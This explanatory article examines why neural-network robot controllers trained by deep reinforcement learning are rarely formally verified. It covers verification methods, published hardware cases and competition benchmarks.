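# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers in physical systems are rarely formally verified

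## What does it mean to verify a learned robot controller?

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. Engineers traditionally wrote it by hand, based on the physics of the machine. Many newer robots instead use a neural network trained by trial and error, a method called deep reinforcement learning (DRL). During training, the network steers a robot, usually a simulated one, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a numerical score for the results, called the reward.

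Formal verification comes from software and chip design. To formally verify a system is to prove, mostly by computer, that it meets a written requirement in every situation the requirement covers. This is attractive for robotics because sensors can produce more combinations of readings than anyone could test, and a proof covers all of them. Programs that produce such proofs for neural networks exist, but researchers have seldom applied them to a DRL controller on a physical machine, partly because such a proof establishes much less than that the robot is safe.

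### What training rewards

A robot's policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies small policies for the Turtlebot 3, an inexpensive wheeled robot common in research laboratories. Each policy is a neural network that takes nine numbers as input: seven distances from a lidar (a sensor that measures range with laser beams), plus the angle and the distance to a target. It outputs three scores, for moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the robot carries out one of these actions before the next readings arrive. Between the input and the output are two layers of 16 artificial neurons. The network uses only weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron in the two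 layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU to the result.

During training, a DRL algorithm searches for weights that maximise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the Turtlebot case, the reward at each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus a time penalty of 0.001. Reaching the target added 1, and a collision subtracted 1.

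Expected reward can hide rare failures because it averages over runs. Suppose a policy collides in one run out of 10,000 and otherwise arrives. The final reward is 2 lower for a collision than for an arrival, so the rare crash lowers the average final reward by 0.0002, a fifth of the penalty for one extra step. Such a small difference gives a training algorithm almost no signal to remove the flaw, and anyone reading the average is very unlikely to notice it.

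*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) measured how often a trained controller fails. The DeepMind team trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using about 300,000 episodes (complete runs). The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. These falls began from starting poses drawn from the same distribution as those in training, and nobody had altered the inputs to provoke them.

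If each run fails with probability ε, random testing needs about 3/ε runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching such a policy. The probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−εN) and drops below 5 per cent when N is about 3/ε. For the humanoid, this means about 330,000 test episodes, more than it was trained on. Someone who stopped at 110,000 would still see no falls more than a third of the time. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

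Amir and colleagues kept 780 Turtlebot policies that each had a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training. For 752 of them, a verifier then found inputs on which the policy would drive the robot into an obstacle it could have avoided.

### The question a verifier answers

Classical software verification often proves that a program computes exactly the mathematical function it is supposed to compute. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, point out that this makes no sense for a neural network, because people train networks when they cannot write the function down. They can still write down a property the network should have, such as "If there is a wall right in front, do not go forward," which does not specify which way to turn.

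To make it checkable, an engineer supplies three things. N is the trained network, with its weights fixed. P is a condition on the inputs, and it marks out the situations of interest. Q is a condition on the outputs, and by the usual convention it describes the *forbidden* behaviour. The verifier, meaning the program that attempts the proof, then has one question to settle:

Is there an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true?

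For the Turtlebot, P holds when the lidar beam pointing ahead measures a distance so short that one step forward would cause a collision, the other beams show room to turn, and the target is still some way off. Q holds when the network's output selects "forward". Infinitely many inputs satisfy P, because each distance can take any value in a range. Together, P and Q form the specification, which states precisely what the controller must not do and when.

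The answer SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that such an x exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. An engineer can feed this input to the network and observe the wrong action. UNSAT means that no such x exists anywhere in P, so the property is proved for every input P covers. The two answers are easy to mix up because UNSAT is the desired result. Notation adds to the confusion because Landers and Doryab, for instance, write their output condition for the behaviour they *want*, so the same symbol may mean opposite things in two papers.

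The verifier often reaches its time limit, which Amir and colleagues set at twelve hours, without giving an answer. A timeout does not show whether the property holds. Even a long search that finds no counterexample is not weak evidence of safety, since the search may have run long only because the problem is large.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness is essential, because a proof from an unsound verifier doesn't guarantee that the property holds. Many tools give up completeness to run faster.

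### A network small enough to check by hand

Here is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Let P say that x lies between 0 and 1, and let Q say that y is at least 0.6. Can y reach 0.6?

Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the way to proceed is to go through the cases.

- Suppose x is 0.5 or more. Then the first term equals x − 0.5 and the second is zero, so y = x − 0.5. For y to reach 0.6, x would have to be at least 1.1, and P allows nothing above 1.
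- Suppose x is less than 0.5. Now the first term is zero and y = 0.5 − x. For y to reach 0.6, x would have to be −0.1 or lower, and P allows nothing below 0.

Both cases end in a contradiction, and together they cover every permitted x, so the answer is UNSAT. The largest value y takes is 0.5, which it reaches only at the two ends of the range. If Q had required y to be at least 0.4, the answer would have been SAT, with x = 0.95 as one counterexample, because it gives y = 0.45.

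Testing a thousand random values of x would also have given y below 0.6 every time, and a tester might reasonably have become confident. But those tests would not prove that y stays below 0.6 at the points between them. The case split does prove it, because within each case the graph of y against x is a straight line, so y never goes outside the range set by its values at the two ends.

The example also shows why verification can take so much computation. Two neurons gave two cases worth considering, but in general every ReLU can double the number of cases, so the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. A faster method bounds the two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 0.5, so their sum lies between 0 and 1. This bound is correct and needs no case analysis, but it does not answer the question, because 0.6 is inside the range. The range is too wide because the method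 ignores that the two terms cannot both be large for the same x. A verifier that stopped there would be sound but incomplete, because its bounds would be correct but it would have to report "unknown" about a property that holds.

### One decision or a whole run

So far the verifier has checked one input and one output, which may be all there is to check for an image classifier. But a robot's action changes what its sensors read next, and the network then runs again on the new readings.

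Suppose a verifier has proved that a Turtlebot policy never outputs "forward" when a visible obstacle blocks the way. The robot reaches a wall with the target behind it, and the policy outputs "left". The robot turns 30 degrees, and with the new readings the policy outputs "right". The robot turns back to where it was, so its readings are the same as at the start. This policy is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, so the robot keeps turning left and right indefinitely. It never reaches the target, even though every decision satisfies the proved property.

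Step-wise verification checks a policy's decisions one at a time, without modelling what happens next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls it the most mature class of tools for DRL. This is because an off-the-shelf neural network verifier can do it without any information about robots. Closed-loop verification checks the policy together with a model of the robot and its surroundings over time, so it accounts for how each output affects the next input. The survey calls methods that cover more than a single decision "multi-step", and warns that a policy that passes at every step can still break a safety rule over a long run as small errors accumulate. In the Turtlebot example the robot only wastes time, but a drone could pass every one-step check and still crash because it entered a corridor too fast to stop.

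Of the two Turtlebot properties, "never hit anything" is a safety property, meaning that something bad must not happen, and "eventually reach the target" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must happen at some point. A single step can disprove only the safety property. A verifier would need a map to prove in general that the robot arrives, and the robot has none, so Amir and colleagues checked whether the policy could enter certain repeating patterns of turning in place. They chained several copies of the network and required each copy's inputs to match the turn that the previous copy had output. The left-right loop takes two copies, and a full rotation in steps of 30 degrees takes twelve.

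Verification takes much more computation when calls to the network are chained. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t consecutive calls of a network with n neurons amounts to checking one network with t × n neurons, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n). For the Turtlebot policy, twelve calls turn 32 ReLU neurons into 384. Amir and colleagues found that one-step queries usually finished within seconds, two-step queries within minutes, and twelve-step queries within a few hours. Of all their queries, 9.6 per cent hit the time limit, and all of those were twelve-step queries.

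### Reachable sets and false alarms

The most common approach to closed-loop questions is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could get into. In its simplest form, given in Everett's *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), the analysis starts from R₀, the set of possible starting states. Applying the policy and the model of the robot to every state in R₀ gives R₁, the set of states possible one step later, and so on up to R_N. The controller passes if none of these sets contains a state the robot must avoid and the last one lies entirely inside the goal. One can also work backwards from the unsafe states and compute every state that could lead into them. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), this backward set separates the states from which safety is guaranteed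 from those from which it is not.

Computing the exact sets is intractable for a realistic network, so tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set, and the system is proved safe as modelled. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the robot may never be able to reach them.

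The small network above shows how this happens. Suppose it controls a cart on a track, where x is the cart's position and y is how far the cart advances in the next step. The cart starts between 0 and 0.25, and there is a wall at 0.7. For these starting positions y = 0.5 − x, so the next position is always x + (0.5 − x) = 0.5. At 0.5 the network outputs zero, so the cart stays there, 0.2 short of the wall.

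A tool can bound the network first and the motion afterwards. For x between 0 and 0.25, the output y lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The tool adds the smallest values and then the largest, which puts the next position between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that includes the wall. The upper bound combines the largest starting position with the largest advance, which no real run does, because the cart advances less the further along it starts. After one more step, the range grows to between 0.25 and 1, although the real cart does not move during that step. Everett describes the same effect in general terms, with overly wide bounds on the network's outputs compounding over time.

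So an overlap doesn't establish whether the controller is safe or unsafe, unless the over-approximated set lies *wholly* inside the unsafe region. In that case the true set does too, and the violation is real. Otherwise, an engineer can look for an actual run that fails or compute tighter bounds, typically by cutting the starting set into smaller pieces, which takes more computing time. Landers and Doryab state that a specification fails whenever the reachable set is not contained in the permitted one. That is correct for the exact reachable set, which is how they define it, but wrong for the over-approximated sets that most tools compute.

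### What other checks can establish

Testing takes less effort than proof. Random testing takes the least, but the humanoid shows its limits. In falsification, a program searches for a run that breaks the specification. Uesato and colleagues did this by training a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the same policy, which fell more often. They then tried the conditions with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, their search needed 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, against 110,000 for random testing. They note that this gain depends on the finished policy failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures.

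A falsification search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. Amir and colleagues showed this for the Turtlebot by running a gradient attack, a search that follows the slope of the network's output towards bad behaviour, on the same collision questions that their verifier had answered. The verifier found violations in 2,126 cases and the attack in 1,421, a third fewer. Anyone relying on the attack alone could not have told the 705 missed cases from those with no violation. A complete verifier could supply the full count because the networks were tiny.

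Statistical verification instead uses a sample of runs to bound the probability of failure at a stated confidence level. Sampling risky starting conditions more often, then correcting for the bias this introduces, can reduce the number of runs needed. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with this method to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 510,000 with plain random sampling. The bound applies only to runs drawn from the distribution the evaluator assumed, so it may no longer hold if the robot moves to a building with different corridors.

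Finally, a shield is a runtime component that replaces the policy's action when that action would break a safety rule. It is meant to keep unsafe actions from reaching the motors, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the policy.

| Method | When it finds a failure | When it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The failure is real, at least in the simulator | The runs tried were fine |
| Falsification | The same, usually after far fewer runs | This search came up empty; failures may remain |
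| Statistical verification | The failure counts towards the estimated rate | The failure rate is below a bound, at a stated confidence, for the assumed distribution of runs |
| Shield | It replaces the action | The rule holds during operation, if the shield's own check and fallback action are right |
| Step-wise proof | A counterexample input, possibly one the robot would never meet | No single decision covered by P breaks the rule |
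| Closed-loop proof | A failing run of the model or, with over-approximated sets, perhaps a false alarm | No run of the model from the starting set breaks the rule within the period checked |

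## How rare is verification on physical systems, and how do we know?

Most of the DRL policies that researchers have verified have only controlled simulated machines. When they presented their Turtlebot study in 2022, Amir and colleagues wrote that DRL systems and verification tools were both plentiful, but that "little work" had shown the tools to be useful on real-world DRL systems. They gave no count and described no search of the literature. The remark also comes from the introduction to a paper meant to fill this gap, so they had an interest in describing the gap as wide. They may well be right, but the claim needs support from other sources.

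### Four levels of application

Whether verification has reached "real" robots depends on what one counts. It helps to separate four levels:

1. Network alone: a program checks the trained policy's outputs over a set of inputs, and nobody models how the robot moves.
2. Closed-loop model: the check covers the policy together with equations for the robot and its surroundings.
3. Hardware trial: a policy that a verifier has analysed also runs on the physical machine, so people can compare its behaviour with the verdict.
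4. Proof-based release: a maker puts a product into use partly because a proof about its policy succeeded.

The order reflects how close the work comes to a robot in daily use, not how strong the proofs are. A controller tested on a robot may have been verified only for single decisions, while a controller verified over a long run of a model may never be tested on one.

Descriptions of research can blur these levels. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) trained policies for a Turtlebot 3 and a commercial robot arm, and called both "real robotic applications". The robots are real products, but the researchers reported no physical trials and checked only the network. For example, they checked whether the Turtlebot's policy would turn right, wherever the target was, if one obstacle was close on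 its left and another was in front. They also checked whether an arm joint at the end of its range would turn any further.

The method is also not a proof, which is why Corsi and colleagues call it semi-formal. It divides the input region into small boxes, runs the network on sampled points in each box, and uses the highest and lowest outputs as the bounds. Unlike a sound verifier's bounds, these tend to be too narrow, so they can miss a violation. In one comparison, the network's output varied by about 0.0091 over the whole input region, which the team estimated from ten million samples. Neurify, a formal verifier, gave a range of 11, more than a thousand times too wide. Sampling 20 points gave 0.0063, which is much closer but leaves out part of the true range.

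The study still gave a good reason to look beyond rewards and success rates. Corsi and colleagues measured the safe rate, the share of the input region in which a property held. For the Turtlebot, this rate dropped around training epoch 25,000, although the robot was still reaching its targets. The policy had begun to learn shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles.

### The published cases

Verona researchers also applied these ideas to surgery. In 2021 Pore and colleagues trained a policy to pull back tissue with robotic instruments and analysed how likely it was to reach unsafe configurations. In 2023 a related team trained 300 policies to steer an endoscope through a colon and used verification to find the three that met all its safety properties. Both studies were done in simulation. In 2024 Mandal and colleagues used a closed-loop model to verify controllers for a simulated spacecraft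 docking. They used certificates, which are mathematical functions whose existence proves that a system stays safe or reaches its goal.

Two studies included tests on hardware. In the earlier one, *Case Study* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania trained neural networks to steer a small racing car along hallways using only lidar readings. They wrote equations for the car's motion and for the distance each laser beam would measure. A tool called Verisig then computed which states the car could reach in seven seconds, long enough to round a corner, to check that it never came within 0.3 metres of a wall. Verisig completed the proof for ten of the 12 controllers. The team then drove all 12 in a real hallway, ten times in each of two versions, for a total of 240 runs.

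Amir and colleagues ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and reported that those their verifier had rejected did misbehave. This confirms that the counterexamples were not just artefacts of the encoding, but it is much weaker evidence that the policies that passed behave correctly. The racing-car trials tested that more difficult question, since most of the controllers on the track had a completed proof.

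| Case | Level reached | What the check covered | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020 | Hardware trial | Seven seconds of driving in a closed-loop model | 240 runs in a hallway |
| Turtlebot 3 and robot arm, Corsi and colleagues, 2020 | Network alone | Single decisions, by sampling | None reported |
| Tissue retraction, Pore and colleagues, 2021 | Network alone | Likelihood of unsafe configurations | None; virtual scene |
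| Turtlebot 3, Amir and colleagues, 2022 | Hardware trial | Single decisions and up to 12 turns in place | Runs of policies that had failed the check |
| Colonoscopy, Verona, 2023 | Network alone | Safety properties of 300 policies | None; virtual colon |
| Spacecraft docking, Mandal and colleagues, 2024 | Closed-loop model | Certificates for staying safe and arriving | None; simulation |

The table includes no proof-based release because no public case is known. The table is not exhaustive, and a thorough search might well add hardware trials, especially recent ones. But the overlap in authorship suggests that the field is small. Corsi and Farinelli helped write four of the six studies, including the Turtlebot paper with Amir, who also helped write the docking study. Only the racing-car study involved none of the three.

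### Who was first?

Amir and colleagues claim in their abstract, introduction and conclusion that their work is a first, but they word the claim differently each time. The racing-car study is two years older and is relevant to all three versions. Amir and colleagues do not cite it, though they do cite another 2020 paper by Ivanov's group, on verifying systems with neural network controllers.

The broadest claim by Amir and colleagues, in their conclusion, does not hold as worded. They wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to demonstrate formal verification on "multistep properties of actual, real-world robotic navigation platforms". The racing car is also a real machine that navigates by lidar, and keeping clear of the walls for seven seconds is a multistep property. At ten lidar readings a second, it involves about 70 decisions in a row, compared with at most 12 in the Turtlebot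 queries.

Part of the claim can still hold if "navigation" means travelling to a target through unknown surroundings. The racing car had no target, and Ivanov and colleagues checked only whether it would come too close to a wall in hallways whose dimensions they knew. The Turtlebot team worked without a map, and its loop checks concerned progress towards the target.

The introduction makes a more defensible claim, that nobody had yet used off-the-shelf verifiers to find both unsafe and suboptimal DRL robot controllers that existing incomplete methods would miss. Amir and colleagues looked for poor policies as well as dangerous ones and measured what a gradient attack failed to find, while Ivanov and colleagues did neither. Using an off-the-shelf verifier is arguably not a difference between the two studies, because Verisig already existed in 2020. Its makers were on the racing-car team,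 but Guy Katz, who co-wrote the Turtlebot paper, had also helped build Marabou, the verifier used there.

According to its abstract, the Turtlebot study was the first to establish that verification helps in "identifying and filtering out suboptimal DRL policies in real-world robots". Earlier papers contained parts of this idea. Corsi and colleagues had proposed choosing among policies with similar rewards by their safe rate, though they relied on sampling and reported no robot trials. Ivanov and colleagues had noticed that some networks that were highly sensitive to small input changes were both difficult to verify and unsafe on the real car. But they used this finding to study the gap between the model and the real car, and they tested all 12 controllers on the car, including the two without a completed proof.

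Among the cases in the table, Ivanov and colleagues were the first to verify DRL controllers over time in a model and then run the same controllers on hardware, and Amir and colleagues were the first to sort a large pool of policies with a complete verifier and confirm on a robot that rejected policies were flawed.

### What the surveys add

Two surveys from 2026 help to show whether the remark about "little work" still holds. Manganaris and colleagues at Purdue University, whose survey appeared in February, are the more independent source because they had no part in either hardware study. They write that set propagation, the family of methods that computes reachable sets step by step, has for the most part succeeded only in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors, simplified cars and the double integrator, a textbook system in which the controller sets the acceleration of a point. They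 attribute this to the methods' need for highly accurate, deterministic models in particular formats. They list verification of modern policies "deployed in the real world" among the directions for future research.

Some of the work they describe did involve physical machines, but it addressed related problems. One group used reachability analysis to predict where people might go, so that a real system could navigate safely around them. Others ran monitors on real one-armed and two-armed robots to detect errors while a policy was running. Such a monitor can halt a robot, but it does not prove before deployment that the policy meets a specification.

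In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deploying learned policies. Their view is informed but not independent, because Marzari co-wrote the Turtlebot study and Marchesini co-wrote the 2020 Verona paper. They class most of the methods they list as "RL-ready", meaning that the methods can be applied to a trained policy without much reformulation. This label describes the software, so a method can qualify without anyone having tried it on a robot. Only three of the listed methods analyse more than one step.

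Marzari and colleagues compare verification tools on aircraft collision avoidance, an aircraft manoeuvre called Dubins rejoin, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a simple simulated spacecraft. In these tasks, the tools check whether sensor noise can change a single decision. The field has no standard benchmarks for properties over many steps, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling motion, uncertainty and requirements over time.

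Three years earlier, Landers and Doryab listed the 13 most common test environments for DRL verification. These include the video games Pong and Freeway, a driving simulator, a quadcopter, a video-streaming program and a controller for internet traffic. The list names no particular robot. It also includes pole balancing, which appears in both the Verona study of 2020 and the survey of 2026. Shared tasks like these let researchers compare tools, but the field can make progress on them for years without anyone working on a physical machine.

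Surveys of methods are still a poor way to count hardware trials, because authors organise them by technique and a trial may fill only the last page of a paper about something else. For example, the overview by Marzari and colleagues doesn't include Verisig, the tool behind the racing-car study, so a reader who relied on that overview would miss one of the clearest hardware cases. Judging by the surveys, verification on robots is very unlikely to have become routine, but we can't tell from them whether there have been five hardware trials or fifty.

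### Learned controllers already at work

How rare verification is also depends on how many DRL policies run on physical machines. If hardly any did, we would expect few verified ones. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues wrote that several factors limited the use of DRL for physical systems outside research demonstrations, but that was already becoming less true.

The same year, Bellemare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a learned policy had steered stratospheric balloons, which move sideways by rising or sinking into a suitable wind. Two later *Nature* papers described using DRL to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for fusion research (Degrave and colleagues, 2022), and racing a learned drone controller against human champions (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023). Luo and colleagues described learned control of commercial cooling systems in 2022. In 2024, Lichtlé and colleagues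 published cruise controllers that smooth out stop-and-go traffic, work that Marzari and colleagues cite as a sign of growing interest in deployment. That year, Boston Dynamics also explained how it had added a learned policy to the walking controller of Spot, the four-legged robot it sells.

| System | What the policy controls | Main evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric balloons | Rising and sinking | Simulation, then flights that included a 39-day experiment over the Pacific |
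| Tokamak plasma | Magnetic coils | Simulation, then experiments on the machine in Lausanne |
| Racing drone | Thrust and rotation | 25 races against three champions, of which it won 15 |
| Commercial cooling | Settings of the cooling plant | Live trials at two sites, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent |
| Traffic-smoothing cars | Speed | Simulation built on recorded driving, then road tests |
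| Spot, a legged robot | Part of the walking controller | Simulation and trials on physical robots |

None of these publications presents a formal proof about the policy. Their evidence comes from simulations and physical trials, and much of it concerns performance, such as how long a balloon stayed in range or how much energy a building saved. Physical trials are informative because the real machine includes all the physics that a model leaves out, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures. Even 25 races without a crash would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the crash rate was below about 11 per cent per race under the same racing conditions.

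The six systems in the table were chosen because they are well known, and they are not a representative sample. The lack of proofs is more worrying for some than for others, since a car that misjudges a gap can kill someone, while a crashed racing drone is a nuisance. Still, the table shows that developers could put DRL policies on expensive and sometimes dangerous machines, and publish in leading journals, without verifying the networks.

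### What the record cannot show

A company may verify a controller and never publish the result, because the specification could reveal how its product works and a counterexample could reveal how it fails. The proof might appear only in a safety file seen by the company and perhaps a certifier. The lack of a public case of a proof-based release therefore doesn't show that none exists. It does suggest that the practice is uncommon, since a successful proof is a selling point and the people who build verifiers would probably hear from their industrial users, but this inference rests only on a lack of reports.

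Unreported failures are another source of bias. Ivanov and colleagues tried to verify 16 combinations of network, training method and number of lidar beams, and Verisig did not finish on five of them. They also could not express their lidar model in the other available tools. We know about these failures because enough of the other attempts succeeded to make a paper. A robotics team that got only timeouts after three months of work with a verifier would have little to submit, and a company would have even less reason to mention it.

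The number of published hardware trials is therefore a poor guide to the number of attempts. We cannot tell from the published record whether few developers have tried to verify a policy for a physical robot or many have tried and given up. If few have tried, the reasons are probably their incentives, their training, or tools they never considered using. If many have given up, the obstacles are more likely to be technical, and better incentives alone would only lead to more abandoned attempts.

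## How did verification research and robot learning come to work on different problems?

Formal methods and robotics used to be closer than they are now. Manganaris and colleagues describe how researchers proved properties of robot controllers that came from planning algorithms, optimisation and control theory, without learning. Robots then began to run neural networks, which the older proof techniques could not easily handle, and the programs that could analyse neural networks were developed for other problems.

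### An aircraft benchmark without reinforcement learning

The best-known of these programs is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford presented in 2017. It treats the weighted sums in a network as linear equations and at first allows values that violate the ReLU relations. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. This avoids checking most of the combinations of cases, of which a network with 300 ReLU neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰.

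Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

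One of the properties, similar to the Turtlebot's rule about walls, is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one.

These networks all learned by ordinary supervised training to reproduce a table of numbers, not by trial and error. To build the table, engineers first wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, with penalties for near collisions and needless alerts. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, to calculate the expected penalty of each piece of advice at every point on a grid of situations. The table took up more than two gigabytes, and the networks were used to compress it to under three megabytes.

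An ACAS Xu network resembles a DRL policy, since some DRL algorithms also train a network to score actions. But a table of answers for every grid point had been computed before the ACAS Xu network was trained, so anyone with the table could check the network against it, which is usually not possible for a robot policy because no such table exists.

The networks also seem to have remained a research proposal. In 2020 RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published a standard for ACAS Xu that specifies look-up tables. So the field's standard control benchmark is not a DRL policy, and as far as the public record shows, the avoidance system does not use it.

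### Why images took over

Researchers had meanwhile found that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. This gave verification a second problem, called local robustness, which is to determine whether the network's label for a correctly classified image can change when every pixel may vary by up to a small amount ε.

These specifications take almost no effort to write. Somebody has to think up each ACAS Xu property, whereas a set of 10,000 labelled images supplies 10,000 robustness properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 60 such properties of varying difficulty, chosen from 60,000 that were first run on six image classifiers. This convenience probably did as much as any practical need to make images the field's main subject, though that is an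 inference.

VNN-COMP began in 2020 as an annual comparison of verifiers. Its stated goal in 2021 was an objective comparison of their "scalability and speed" (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*), and twelve teams took part that year. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools.

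### What the competitions contain

In VNN-COMP, an instance is one network with one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks. The table sorts them by their descriptions or, where the organisers had none yet, by their names.

| Subject | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Images: classifying, detecting or generating | 12 | 1,207 |
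| Control | 7 | 488 |
| Other uses, such as text, malware, power grids and engine wear | 5 | 1,555 |
| Networks built or altered to test verifiers | 4 | 312 |
| Unclear | 2 | 56 |

Three of the seven control benchmarks, with 286 of the 488 instances, are ACAS Xu or variants of it. The other four cover an aircraft taxiing by camera, a simulated quadrotor, adaptive cruise control, and a collection of safety certificates for common control tasks. Ladner and colleagues do not describe any of the seven as a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A benchmark outside the control group, about computer systems, may contain an exception. It includes five networks that choose the quality of a video stream. Others have trained DRL policies for this task, but the benchmark's description does not include the training method for these five.

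Even a benchmark designed for robots can test something far from what a robot does. MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves. The movements it cites as examples are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

The competition's file format also shaped the problems. From 2021 to 2025, entrants wrote specifications in VNN-LIB 1.0, which could not express properties that involve running the same network more than once, as any property over several robot decisions does. Chaining copies of the network, as in the Turtlebot study, gets around this, and benchmarks used similar workarounds. The quadrotor benchmark replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers had to handle only ReLUs. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one specification.

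Closed-loop problems have their own yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. It has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 control tasks, including a cart with a spring, two pendulums, a quadrotor and a spacecraft that docks with another. In about half of the tasks, the network learned to imitate an existing controller. The report describes only two networks as trained by reinforcement learning, one for the docking spacecraft and one for a simplified robot that steers around an obstacle.

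Verifying a network together with the system it controls can give a different result from verifying the network alone. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a network related to ACAS Xu advises pilots to climb or descend, and the model includes the pilot's response and the resulting flight path. The tool CORA checked four starting climb rates. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, CORA proved one case safe and found violations in the other three.

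Of the 42 benchmarks in the two competitions, 19 are control tasks and two have controllers that the reports describe as trained by reinforcement learning. Neither report mentions running any of them on hardware. The benchmark most likely to have been run on hardware is a pole balanced on a cart. Its description gives the pole's length (41 centimetres) and mass (80 grams), a friction value and a control delay, which may come from a real rig. Sasaki and colleagues do not say where the controller came from.

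### Robot learning went the other way

Robot learning researchers faced a different problem in 2017, because policies trained in a simulator often failed on the real machine. That year Tobin and colleagues proposed domain randomisation as a remedy. They trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, so that a real photograph would look like one more variation. In 2018 OpenAI applied the same method to physics, varying friction, masses and other quantities while a simulated hand learned to turn a block, and then ran the policy on a real robot hand.

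Simulators also became much faster. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. They trained a policy to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and transferred their policies to a real four-legged robot. When retraining takes minutes, a team that finds a flaw may prefer to add more variation to the simulation and retrain rather than spend hours on a proof for each version. This is an inference about motives, but it fits how the methods work.

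More recently, robotics groups have turned to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, presented in 2023, had up to 55 billion parameters, while the ARCH-COMP controllers have at most a thousand neurons. Many of the newer models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations, so they are not strictly DRL policies, but they attract researchers and money, and no verifier was built for them.

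Manganaris and colleagues connect this path to Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that scale with data and computing power tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. Such knowledge, including a short list of meaningful inputs and a compact model of the motion, makes policies easier to verify. Roboticists therefore often removed it as they made policies more capable.

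### What each community rewards

The VNN-COMP rules show what counts as success in verification. A tool gets 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes within the time limit, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, which is sensible in a field that depends on soundness. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark has equal weight, so a benchmark of aircraft safety rules counts as much as one of random formulas turned into networks.

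The entrants also help choose the problems. Since 2024, a benchmark has entered the main track only if at least half of them voted for it. The adaptive cruise control benchmark and the two new ACAS Xu variants didn't get enough votes in 2026, perhaps because they came only in the new format.

The four benchmarks that exist to test verifiers show how far a field can go in working on problems it created itself. One of them, ReluSplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It was designed to replace instances that had become too easy or were hopelessly difficult. This is useful for comparing tools, but a robot developer would have no reason to do it, because they want the network that is easiest to verify and still does the job.

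The six deployed systems discussed earlier suggest that robotics research is judged by whether the machine does its task, so a paper can succeed without a proof. A verification paper can succeed by presenting a faster solver or a newly solved benchmark, and it doesn't need a robot experiment.

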